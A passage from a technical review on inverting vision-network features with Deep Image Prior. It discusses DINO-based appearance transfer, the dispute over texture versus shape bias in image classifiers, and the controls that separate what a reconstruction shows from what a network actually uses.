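In one result, Splice transfers a duck's plumage to five ducks in another photograph, matching each body part to its counterpart. In about 7,000 judgements, people chose whether Splice or another method better combined the structure of one image with the appearance of the other. The table shows how often they chose Splice.

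| Alternative | Varied object pairs | Mountains | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping Autoencoder, trained on images of one kind | not applicable | 56.3% | 71.8% |
| STROTSS, which uses features of a convolutional network | 79.0% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| WCT², which changes only colours | 83.1% | 60.3% | 61.0% |

Tumanyan and colleagues also measured how well the objects' outlines in the output overlapped with those in the structure photograph. For the varied pairs, their method scored 0.88, WCT² scored 0.89 and STROTSS scored 0.83.

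This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction because the method could easily have failed. If [CLS] had fixed the layout of the appearance photograph, matching it would have moved objects out of place and reduced the overlap. If S had fixed the texture, the second term would have penalised the new appearance. The two descriptions are evidently separate enough for one image to match both.

The 2023 extension, SpliceNet, gives the clearest evidence about [CLS]. This network learns from many pairs of images of one kind and receives only the 768 numbers of [CLS] from the appearance photograph. Any appearance specific to that photograph must therefore come from the token, although the training images can supply typical details. People preferred SpliceNet's results to those of Splice in 69.8% to 93.8% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The transferred appearance includes colour, even though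 DINO's training alters colours. As with the contrastive networks, a representation can be insensitive to colour changes and still contain colour information.

The success is weaker evidence that [CLS] is free of layout information. Splice receives the structure photograph directly and could copy much of the layout from it, whatever [CLS] contains. S does contribute, since removing the second term distorted the shape of some pears. But the experiment shows only that any layout information in [CLS] is weak enough for the other terms to override. Splice is also not independent of DIP's bias, because its generator is another convolutional network that starts from random weights. The human judgements do not isolate the transformer's contribution either, since the rival methods differ in much more than their features.

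Splice could not match a bird with an aeroplane, so the correspondence between parts depends on which objects DINO represents as related. When the appearance photograph contained several different objects, SpliceNet blended their appearances. Tumanyan and colleagues attribute this to [CLS], which would mean that the token does not encode which object has which appearance. But SpliceNet may be partly responsible, because it uses the token to adjust filters that act the same way at every position.

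### How hard transformers are to invert

The evidence is mixed on whether a convolutional generator suits convolutional networks better than it suits transformers, and how a network was trained seems to matter at least as much as its architecture. Oz and colleagues inverted the [CLS] tokens of four transformers to recover a classifier's training images. DINO and a transformer trained on labels gave the best pictures, DINOv2 was harder to invert, and CLIP's pictures were poor. They also report, without measurements, that VGG, a convolutional network, was harder to invert than the transformers.

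Two studies of other inversion methods also suggest that the architecture is not decisive. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), reconstructions from an ordinary convolutional CLIP model and an ordinary DINO transformer showed only adversarial noise, while versions trained to resist such noise gave better pictures. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports that transformers recovered an image's structure well from different starting noise. It conjectures that dividing the image into patches preserves the layout.

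The choice of features explains some of the difficulty. With a convolutional grid or the keys, every position has its own target, so an error shows where to change the picture. With [CLS], one list of 768 numbers has to guide all 784 patches, so the error indicates what is missing but not much about where it belongs. Attention probably makes this worse, because its weights depend on the current picture. Early in a run, when the generator's output looks nothing like a photograph, the weights may direct corrections to the wrong patches. None of these studies tested that explanation, but it fits the fact that DIP works well on the patch features of DINOv2's lower and middle layers, from which *Readout Representation* recovered images even after perturbing the features.

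The loss function can also degrade the pictures. Oz and colleagues multiplied DINO's [CLS] token by factors from 0.1 to 10 and inverted the results with squared error. The pictures changed greatly and were sometimes hard to recognise, so the team switched to cosine similarity, which ignores the token's magnitude. This matters when the magnitude is unknown, as it was for their recovered tokens. With the correct magnitude, both losses gave pictures of similar quality.

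The most recent study, *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), inverted the global features of several transformers, including DINOv2. The table compares its DIP settings with those of the other work on global tokens.

| Study | Generator | Loss | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oz and colleagues | U-Net | cosine similarity | 20,000 |
| *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* | U-Net | squared error | 20,000 |
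| Li and colleagues | convolutional, with skip connections | cosine distance | 3,000 |
| *Playing with Vision Embeddings* | untrained transformer | cosine similarity plus total variation | not given |

Li and colleagues also inverted the same features without a prior, and with an image generator trained on photographs as the prior. In their examples, stronger priors could make the pictures more plausible while changing the subject's identity, pose or layout. They chose the examples partly for visual quality, so the examples don't show how often such changes occur. But when inverting a global token produces a tidy scene, the arrangement may well come from the prior.

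## Texture, and whether a network uses what can be reconstructed

Texture is harder to study with DIP than layout, shape or colour. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, so texture is a good test of how far one can infer a network's decisions from a reconstruction.

### What counts as texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as an elephant's flank, where every patch has much the same mix of wrinkles and greys. By this definition, many bottles side by side are a texture, although a single bottle is an object. The paper defines an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline, such as the edge of an ear against the head.

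Other researchers define shape and texture differently. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) counts only the silhouette as shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also includes the contours of an object's parts, which it calls local shape, and counts fine surface detail as texture. Shape and texture overlap at small scales, since a texture can contain small shapes, such as the individual bottles. This overlap causes part of the dispute described below.

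### Why a DIP picture is poor evidence about texture

Suppose a reconstruction of a fox shows smooth orange where the fur should be. The layer may have lost the fur, or the run may have stopped too soon, since the generator fits fine detail last, as Shi and colleagues measured. A longer run can sometimes show which happened. If the right fur appears after 10,000 iterations but not after 3,000, the features probably contained it, because DIP uses no other photographs of foxes.

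Fur that does appear is ambiguous too. If the features determine the fur on the fox's head but not on its back, the generator may cover the back with similar fur, as it filled the holes that Ulyanov and colleagues cut in photographs. Because a texture has the same statistics everywhere, a viewer cannot tell the copied fur from fur that the features determined. Repeating the run with new random weights can expose an arbitrary hue, but it would help less here, because the generator would probably copy the fur every time.

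Outlines are easier to trust than texture. An outline doesn't repeat across the picture, so the generator can't copy it from elsewhere, and random weights are very unlikely to produce a fox's outline in the right place.

### Outlines in the pictures, texture in the decisions

Inversions recover outlines from deep layers of ImageNet classifiers, often even from AlexNet's fully connected layers. However, Geirhos and colleagues found that AlexNet and three similar networks follow texture more often than shape, so a recoverable outline of a fox doesn't show that AlexNet recognises the fox by its shape.

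Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. All four networks classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

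The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A network can do fairly well on ImageNet using texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only combine information within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. But the ResNet-50 architecture doesn't force a network to rely on texture more than shape. An ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when they trained it on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the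 style of a random painting.

### Information held and information used

The inversions and the cue-conflict test don't contradict each other, because a layer can hold information that later layers largely ignore. Suppose a layer outputs three numbers: o for outline, t for texture and c for hue. Outline and texture are each 1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. The rest of the network computes

s = o + 2t + 0c

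and answers "cat" if s is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. An ordinary cat gives s = 3. A cat with elephant skin gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is "elephant".

Feature inversion of this layer minimises

(o − o₀)² + (t − t₀)² + (c − c₀)²,

where o₀, t₀ and c₀ are the original's values. An error in any of the three numbers counts equally. The search therefore has as much reason to recover the hue, which has no effect on the answer, as the texture, which has the most.

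Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that something similar happens in real networks. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fed them the cue-conflict images, and trained linear classifiers to predict either the shape category or the texture category from the features. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table compares these classifiers with the networks' own answers, many of which matched neither category.

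| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own answer matches the shape | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Network's own answer matches the texture | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| Linear classifier predicts the shape | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear classifier predicts the texture | 65.6% | 80.9% |

The AlexNet classifiers used convolutional features, and those for ResNet-50 used the final 7 × 7 grid, the same layer that Zhao and colleagues inverted. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture, although the network relies more on texture when it classifies images. Shape accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, and in ResNet-50 it fell when the network averaged the grid. The linear classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not, but they could decode shape only because the features contained it.

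Islam and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained a small read-out network on the features of a frozen ResNet-50 to mark which pixels belong to an object. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over object and background. The score was 79.8% with ImageNet features, 82.2% when they trained the whole network for the task, and 58.0% with an untrained ResNet-50. The ImageNet features therefore contained almost as much silhouette information as features trained for the task.

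Training strongly affects how much of this information a network uses in its answer. Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% by adding colour changes, blur and noise to the training images, cropping them less severely and training for longer, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The training task had a smaller effect. The contrastive network SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a supervised network, but a supervised network trained with SimCLR's image alterations reached 40.4%.

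### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict test. The repainted images carry over colours and bits of contour along with the texture, and the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more area than the shape. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

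Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the blocks, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose blocks were about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered images.

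| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. This pattern holds only for everyday photographs. Networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and those trained on medical images often depended on colour.

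This conclusion is compatible with the cue-conflict results. In the three-number example, removing the texture from an ordinary cat (t = 0) leaves s = 1, so the answer is still "cat", even though texture wins every conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cue preference (which cue wins a conflict) from feature reliance (how much recognition suffers without a cue).

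They also challenge Burgert and colleagues' comparison of shape with texture. A large drop in accuracy may mean that the network relies on a property, but it may also mean that the alteration destroyed more of what distinguishes the categories. Burgert and colleagues' own image measurements suggest that the alterations were uneven: the filter left about half of the texture score, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape score. These two scores have no common scale, so Jiang and colleagues devised one. From fixed, hand-designed image measurements, they compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and then

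damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Blurring the images weakened texture, and warping them disrupted shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which again suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

The matching explains only part of this reversal, because Jiang and colleagues had also replaced shuffling with warping, which creates no artificial edges between blocks. At the fixed settings they tried before matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blur also damages contours, and it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. Some of the apparent reliance on texture may therefore be the reliance on local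 shape that Burgert and colleagues proposed.

Whether networks prefer texture to shape is also disputed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, only 4% of answers on the cue-conflict images matched the shape and 21% the texture. People also often disagreed about what the textures were. Kim and colleagues therefore built a set of 6,000 images that each show a clear shape or a clear texture. On a scale where 1 means texture only, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the new score measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself, so it doesn't show which cue the network would follow when the two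 conflict.

The original observation still stands as of 2026. Ordinary ImageNet-trained convolutional networks usually follow texture on style-transfer images. It is fairly clear that training matters more than convolution itself, since changes in training shifted the results in three of these studies. How much these networks rely on texture to recognise ordinary photographs is unsettled, because the answer depends on how researchers weaken shape and texture.

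### From the picture to the decision, premise by premise

The tempting inference from a reconstruction has three statements, where P is some property such as the fox's outline:

1. The picture shows P.
2. So the network represents P, meaning that the features of the inverted layer contain information about it.
3. So the network relies on P to classify the image.

The step from 1 to 2 can be sound, but only if P came from the features and not from the generator. That is plausible for an outline in the right place and doubtful for fur. Hermann et al. and Islam et al. also found shape information without generating any pictures, which independently supports the step for outlines.

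The step from 2 to 3 fails. Feature inversion runs the studied network only as far as the chosen layer. Giving all the later layers random weights would leave the network unable to recognise anything, but it would not change the target features, the feature loss or the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore contains no evidence about what the later layers do with P.

Inverting the last layer doesn't fully settle whether a network uses what can be reconstructed. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's apple test, the decoder recovered the hue, but this shows only that AlexNet's last layer contains it, possibly in scores too low to affect the top label. AlexNet's top label also changed with the hue, and that change shows that the network uses colour.

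### Changing the features and measuring the effect

To establish that a network uses P, one has to change P inside the network, run the remaining layers and see whether the answer changes. In the simplest case, P corresponds to one direction u (a list of numbers of length 1) in the features φ, and the intervention removes the part of φ that lies along it:

φ′ = φ − (φ · u)u.

In the three-number example, removing texture from an ordinary cat changes (1, 1, c) to (1, 0, c), and s falls from 3 to 1. Removing the outline lowers s to 2, and removing the hue leaves it at 3. These changes in s measure how much the network uses each feature, which could not be learned from the reconstruction.

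Real networks seldom store a property so neatly. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists several methods that remove all the information about a property that a linear classifier could find, and stresses that an edit must not damage unrelated information. Setting features to zero often causes such damage, because the later layers may never have received such values in training. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaces features with their average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to one image but keeps the values in their usual range. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another image. Each of these methods needs a control that changes an equal number of other features, to show how much of the effect is general damage.

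Islam and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-50 shows why. They ranked the 2,048 channels of the last stage by how similarly each responded to pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, then ranked them again using pairs with the same texture but different shapes. They set the 300 highest-ranked channels to zero and measured how well a previously trained read-out network, which they did not retrain, assigned each pixel to its category. As a control, they did the same with 300 "residual" channels, which they associate with neither shape nor texture. The scores are average overlaps, as before.

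| Channels set to zero | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 300 shape channels | 38.0% | 25.8% |
| 300 texture channels | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| 300 residual channels | 40.0% | 30.1% |

Removing the shape channels from the ImageNet network lowers its score by 12.9 points, but removing residual channels (last row) lowers it by 10.9, so at most about 2 points of the loss are specific to shape. As expected, texture channels matter more than shape channels in the ImageNet network and less in the Stylized-ImageNet one, but the differences are only 0.4 and 2.1 points. When the read-out only had to mark the object's silhouette, though, removing texture channels hurt the Stylized-ImageNet network more than removing shape channels did. The two columns shouldn't be compared, because their starting scores match those of read-outs with different numbers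 of layers.

Another limitation is that the experiment shows what Islam and colleagues' read-out uses, whereas the texture-bias debate is about ResNet-50's own classifier. Running that classifier on the same altered features, preferably for cue-conflict images, would show whether its labels depend on the shape channels.

Choosing channels by what they respond to may not reliably identify the ones that matter. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied a network that reconstructs radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. Restoring the 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle did not improve the reconstruction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared removing features used by both a trained classifier and the model with removing the same number of features used only by the classifier. Removing the shared features changed the model's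 output substantially more often.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used activation patching on vision transformers that count objects and measured the effect on their answers. In the last layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the tokens of the objects, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although the classifier could recover little about the count. How easily a property can be recovered from features is therefore not a reliable guide to whether those features affect the answer.

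## What the prior and the optimiser add to the picture

Researchers often choose DIP because it can't bring in content from other photographs. But its assumptions about what images look like are probably stronger than the minimal ones *Readout Representation* describes. A generator with no preference among images would leave noise wherever the features don't determine the picture, and DIP pictures are not noisy. Whatever replaces the noise comes from the generator or from the way the optimiser adjusts it. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledged that their own priors also supplied part of the picture. They wrote that networks discard low-level information that is useful in a visualisation, and that they restricted the search to natural images to "partially recover it".

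### A preference without a training set

Ulyanov and colleagues also used DIP to enlarge photographs, which shows how strongly it favours some images over others. They shrank each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, leaving one pixel for every 16, and searched for a large image that would shrink to the same small one. Many large images would, so the result depends on the prior. The table gives the PSNR for four of their 14 test photographs and the average for all 14. Bicubic interpolation, the simplest method, draws smooth curves between the known pixels.

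| Photograph | Bicubic | TV prior | DIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 24.01 dB | 24.52 dB | 25.71 dB |
| Monarch butterfly | 27.45 dB | 28.46 dB | 29.98 dB |
| Face | 31.34 dB | 31.34 dB | 31.02 dB |
| Baboon | 22.44 dB | 22.34 dB | 22.29 dB |
| Average of all 14 | 26.05 dB | 26.42 dB | 27.00 dB |

DIP does best on average, and its lead is large for the zebra and the butterfly, which have bold, repetitive markings. It does slightly worse than plain interpolation on the baboon, which has fine fur. One would expect both results from a prior that favours smooth and self-similar images. The prior suits most photographs, but it also biases an inversion towards smoothness and self-similarity wherever the features don't determine the image.

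A handcrafted rule can favour certain colours without anyone intending it. In their first study, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised extreme values in each colour channel separately. They later changed the penalty to treat all directions in colour space alike, because the old one might have slightly biased the colours.

Some knowledge of photographs also enters DIP indirectly, through the people who set it up. Ulyanov and colleagues list different generators for different tasks and remark that careful tuning, possibly for each image, gives the best results. People judge the tuning by how good the pictures look.

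### Repeating the run with other seeds

A seed is a number that fixes all the random draws in a run. For DIP, these are the generator's starting weights and its input z. Changing only the seed shows how much of a picture is due to chance.

Suppose the encoder again keeps only brightness, and the target is Y = 60. Suppose also that the starting weights give the generator's output some base colour, and the optimiser then raises red, green and blue by equal amounts until the brightness matches.

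| Seed | Starting colour | Final colour | Final brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 20, 20) | (81, 51, 51), dull red | 60 |
| 2 | (20, 50, 20) | (42, 72, 42), dull green | 60 |
| 3 | (20, 20, 50) | (57, 57, 87), dull blue | 60 |

The three seeds together show that the hue comes from the starting weights and the brightness from the feature. Someone who ran only the first seed might wrongly conclude that the encoder retains red.

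The spread between runs is only part of the error, though. For any single value in the picture, such as the red channel of one pixel,

average of (x − x₀)² = (m − x₀)² + variance,

where x is the value in each run, m is its average over the runs and x₀ is its value in the original. If the original pixel was a strong red, (200, 0, 0), the three red values of 81, 42 and 57 have an average squared error of 19,858. The variance between the runs is 258, or 1.3% of that. The rest is an error that all three runs share. In feature inversion the original is available, so one can calculate both terms, and there are three cases to distinguish.

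| Do the runs agree? | Does their average match the original? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | The features don't determine this property |
| Yes | No | The generator or optimiser makes the same wrong choice every time |
| Yes | Yes | The features determine it, or the generator guesses right every time |

This assumes that every run matches the features about equally well and that only the seed changes. *Improving Richardson--Lucy Deconvolution with Diffusion Priors for Fluorescence Microscopy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to microscope images. It holds the blur, the amount of light and the learned prior fixed, makes 20 reconstructions from different random starts, and uses the spread between them to map what the measurement leaves uncertain. The prior contributed more when the measurement was less informative. If feature inversion behaves similarly, the generator should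 contribute more of the picture at deeper layers.

A handful of runs may not be enough to tell what a layer records, because their results can match by chance. If the layer doesn't record whether a fox faces left or right, and the generator produces each direction half the time, four runs will all show the same direction one time in eight. Ten runs will do so about one time in 500.

The spread also depends on how difficult the studied network makes the optimisation. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that inversion by optimisation depends strongly on the random start, but less so for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. A smaller spread for one network than for another is therefore not enough to show that its features contain more information about the image.

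### When all the seeds agree

The seed check fails when the generator produces the same result from every seed, regardless of what the feature contains. The earlier two-weight generator, with R = a + 0.1b, G = a and B = a − 0.1b, has this problem. If b starts anywhere between −5 and 5, the red and blue values of the final colour differ by less than 2, so every seed gives a near-perfect grey even though the feature contains no information about hue.

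Cheng and colleagues show the same thing in a photograph. They masked out parts of it, filled them with DIP and mapped the variance over many samples. The variance was lower in missing regions near the top left, where the surroundings were uniform. The method had no data for those pixels, and the samples agreed because the generator continues a plain area with more of the same. This is usually right for a sky, but if the mask had covered a bird, the filled region would leave it out.

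Separate runs can produce similar results that still contain errors, even when they all use the same real measurements. *Dynamic MRI Reconstruction Via Dual Deep Priors and Low-Rank Plus Sparse Modeling* (2026) reconstructed a scan from a quarter of the usual data with four seeds. The results varied little, but according to the paper, some structured artefacts may remain.

A better test in such cases is to change the original and see whether the reconstruction changes too. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with the apple, and a decoder that always produced red would have failed on the blue one. For DIP, one would choose an original that goes against the generator's bias, such as a plain sky with a small bird in it. If the bird appears in the reconstruction, the features must have contained it. With the brightness encoder, replacing a red original with a green one of the same brightness would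 not change the reconstruction.

### Changing the generator

Changing the seed varies the starting weights but not the architecture or optimiser settings, which can matter as much. When Ulyanov and colleagues filled a large hole in a photograph, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 changed what appeared in it. The visible pixels were the same both times, so the difference came from the optimiser. Changing the generator's depth or skip connections also changed what filled the hole.

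In most of their experiments, but not in feature inversion, Ulyanov and colleagues extended each layer's grid at the borders with a mirror image of its contents. This choice may affect what appears near the edges of the picture. For some hole-filling tasks, they replaced the random z with two smooth ramps that encode each pixel's position, which they describe as an additional smoothness prior.

One can control for the generator's design by repeating the inversion with generators that differ in depth, upsampling and skip connections, and trusting only the details that appear in every reconstruction. Published inversions differ in these settings, so one can't safely compare a ResNet-50 picture from one paper with a DINO picture from another.

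Agreement between convolutional generators is still limited evidence because even quite different ones share a bias towards low frequencies, as Shi and colleagues found. A comparison with a very different prior is more informative, since content that appears regardless of the prior is much more likely to come from the studied network. *Readout Representation* repeated its VGG-19 inversions by adjusting the pixels directly, without a generator, and its main findings held up. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for transformers.

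### The number of iterations

*Image Modeling* (2026), a review of image priors, lists overfitting after too many iterations as one of DIP's two major weaknesses. The target features in an inversion usually contain no noise to overfit, but the number of iterations still affects the image. A short run can miss fine detail present in the features, and a long run can add detail that isn't in them.

No obvious signal shows when to stop optimising. Shi and colleagues stop when the ratio of blurriness to sharpness in the output settles down. On one test photograph, this saved about 6,100 of 10,000 iterations and lowered quality by only 0.06 dB. But it works only with their modified generator and, as they point out, fails for ordinary DIP, whose output keeps gaining high-frequency content until it fits the target completely.

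It helps to save the picture and the feature loss at several points, say after 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 iterations. Detail probably comes from the features if it appears while the loss is still falling and looks the same for every seed, but probably doesn't if it appears after the loss has levelled off.

It also helps to fit the generator directly to the photograph's pixels, with the same settings, to see what it can draw when no information has been lost. If the fox's whiskers are still missing after 3,000 iterations, their absence from a 3,000-iteration inversion of conv5 is not evidence that conv5 discarded them.

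### The scale of the loss

Squared distance gives the most weight to the features with the largest errors. Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 features, and in the current picture one of them is off by 100 and the others by 1 each. The large error accounts for 10,000 of the total loss of 10,999, or 91%. The optimiser will mostly reduce that one error, even if the other 999 features contain nearly all the information about the image. Dividing each feature by its typical variation over many photographs would correct the imbalance.

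A separate problem is comparing the loss between layers or networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi divided it by the size of the target features,

||Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)||² / ||Φ(x₀)||²,

so that an output of all zeros would have a loss of 1 at any layer. They found that this made "a very significant difference", since otherwise they had to tune the settings for each type of representation.

This measure can make a match look better than it is when features have a large constant part. If one photograph has the features (100, 1) and another has (100, −1), the relative loss between them is only 4/10,001, or 0.04%, even though the photographs are different. Mahendran and Vedaldi's first study avoids this problem by measuring error against the average distance between the features of two different photographs.

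### A poor picture can be a failed search

The original photograph always has a feature loss of exactly zero. If a run ends with a high loss, the search missed a better answer. The resulting picture is not in the pre-image, so whatever is missing from it may still be in the features. A picture is evidence that the layer has lost something only if it matches the features well but differs from the original.

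One can find out why a search failed by fitting the generator to the original image's pixels and calculating the feature loss of the result. If the loss is low, the generator can produce a suitable image, and the failed search got stuck or was stopped too early. If the loss is high, the generator is the cause of the failure, perhaps because it smooths away detail that the studied network is sensitive to.

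In the clearest example, *Readout Representation* got flat, single-colour pictures from a large CLIP transformer. The study shows them for one photograph. Taken at face value, these pictures would mean that CLIP discards the entire image.

If a plain brown square had the same features as a photograph of a dog at some layer, everything the network computes from those features would also be the same. CLIP would match the square with the caption "a dog" as readily as it matches the photograph. Since CLIP tells photographs apart, the square's features must be quite different from the target, and the optimisation must have failed.

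The failure also affected early layers, where a large loss of information is unlikely. The network represents each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 values, with 1,024 numbers, and the first block does little processing. In the study's measurements on 64 photographs, the method also recovered images well from CLIP's lower layers. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the flat pictures. Perhaps the method works for some photographs and fails for others, or fails mainly with the larger of the two CLIP models tested.

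The cause is unknown. *Readout Representation* used the same learning rate, number of iterations and unscaled squared distance for VGG-19, DINOv2 and CLIP, so a few very large features in CLIP could have dominated the loss. Alternatively, an early step may have pushed the generator's output to an extreme. In a generator that ends with a squashing function, as Ulyanov and colleagues' does, an output of 0.999 responds about 250 times less to a change in the weights than an output of 0.5. A uniformly saturated picture would therefore recover very slowly. Rescaling the features would test the first explanation, and lowering the learning rate would test the second. The study's inversions without DIP covered only VGG-19, so they don't show whether the generator was the cause.

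Results with other methods support the view that CLIP keeps plenty of image information. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) used a diffusion model as the prior and found CLIP "much easier to invert" than an image classifier at the same depth. The paper suggests that CLIP retains more of the image because it has to serve many tasks. The diffusion model can add plausible content, but this wouldn't explain why CLIP was easier to invert than the classifier. *Frozen CLIP Priors for Robust Self-Supervised Poisson Inverse Problems* (2026) trained a small decoder to turn CLIP features back into colour images. This is weaker support because the method uses a convolutional version of CLIP and combines features from several depths, including shallow ones.

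### Inverting a network that has learned nothing

Even a clear picture that matches the features well may not reflect anything the network has learned. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) tested this by inverting VGG-19 with random weights instead of trained ones.

They drew each weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.015 and compared this random network with a trained VGG-19 of the same architecture. Both networks pooled by averaging each neighbourhood instead of taking its largest value. The search started from white noise and adjusted the pixels directly, without a generator or regulariser, so a prior can't explain the clarity of the results.

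The random network gave nearly photographic reconstructions from all 16 convolutional and all five pooling layers. Its reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers still showed rough contours. The trained network's reconstructions rarely showed even contours from the fifth pooling layer. At conv5_1, the random network gave a better picture within 100 iterations than the trained network did after 2,000. Doubling the limit to 4,000 didn't improve the trained network's result.

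He et al. built the network one layer at a time, drawing several sets of random weights for each layer and keeping the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. But a version without this selection also did better than the trained network, and the selected network worked on other photographs too.

The first layer shows why random weights can preserve an image. Each of its 64 filters computes a weighted sum of 27 values (3 by 3 pixels in three colours). ReLU sets about half of the sums to zero, but the remaining 32 or so random combinations are normally enough to solve for all 27 values. By the fifth pooling layer, a 256 by 256 image is reduced to 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as it originally contained. Much of the picture can survive even there, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar.

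The size of the gap between the two networks is less certain. He and colleagues plot the loss as an average Euclidean distance. If they measured this distance between features, the two curves aren't comparable, because the trained network had been rescaled to an average activation of 1, while small random weights shrink the activations from layer to layer. The comparison therefore depends mainly on the pictures, which come from a few photographs. The trained network's poor results also don't prove that it had lost the contours, since the optimiser may have got stuck.

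The main conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gap. According to He and colleagues, if an untrained network gives similar visualisations, the visualisations explain the architecture and not the training. A clear image of a fox reconstructed from conv4 shows that the information reached that layer, but not that the network learned to represent foxes, because an untrained network would also produce a clear image.

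Finding out what training contributed requires comparing networks that differ only in their training, ideally including an untrained one. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of supervised and contrastive ResNet-50s comes close to this design but lacks the untrained network. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales later measured sensitivity to hue and included an untrained ResNet-50, which was about as sensitive as the supervised network and much more sensitive than the ordinary contrastive one. Sensitivity to hue therefore seems to be present without training, and the contrastive network learned to respond to hue less.

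### Scoring the pictures

Many of these controls require a measure of how close a picture is to the original. Pixel error is simple, but it penalises small shifts heavily. If the original has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a reconstruction with perfect stripes shifted one pixel to the right is wrong at every pixel and has an average squared error of 65,025. A flat grey picture contains no stripes, yet its error is 16,256, a quarter as large.

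*Readout Representation* mainly uses correlation distance between pixel values, which ignores overall brightness and contrast. A reconstruction that differs from the original only in having half the contrast gets a perfect score. The measure is convenient for comparing different networks, but it cannot show whether a layer has kept the contrast.

Mahendran and Vedaldi object to scoring an inversion by its similarity to the original. To study what a network ignores, they want an image that differs from the original but has the same features, so they measure success by how closely the features match. This tests whether the search worked. A study also needs to compare the result with the original to measure how much of the photograph the inversion recovered.

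Perceptual distance tolerates small shifts better because it compares the features of a third network, Ψ:

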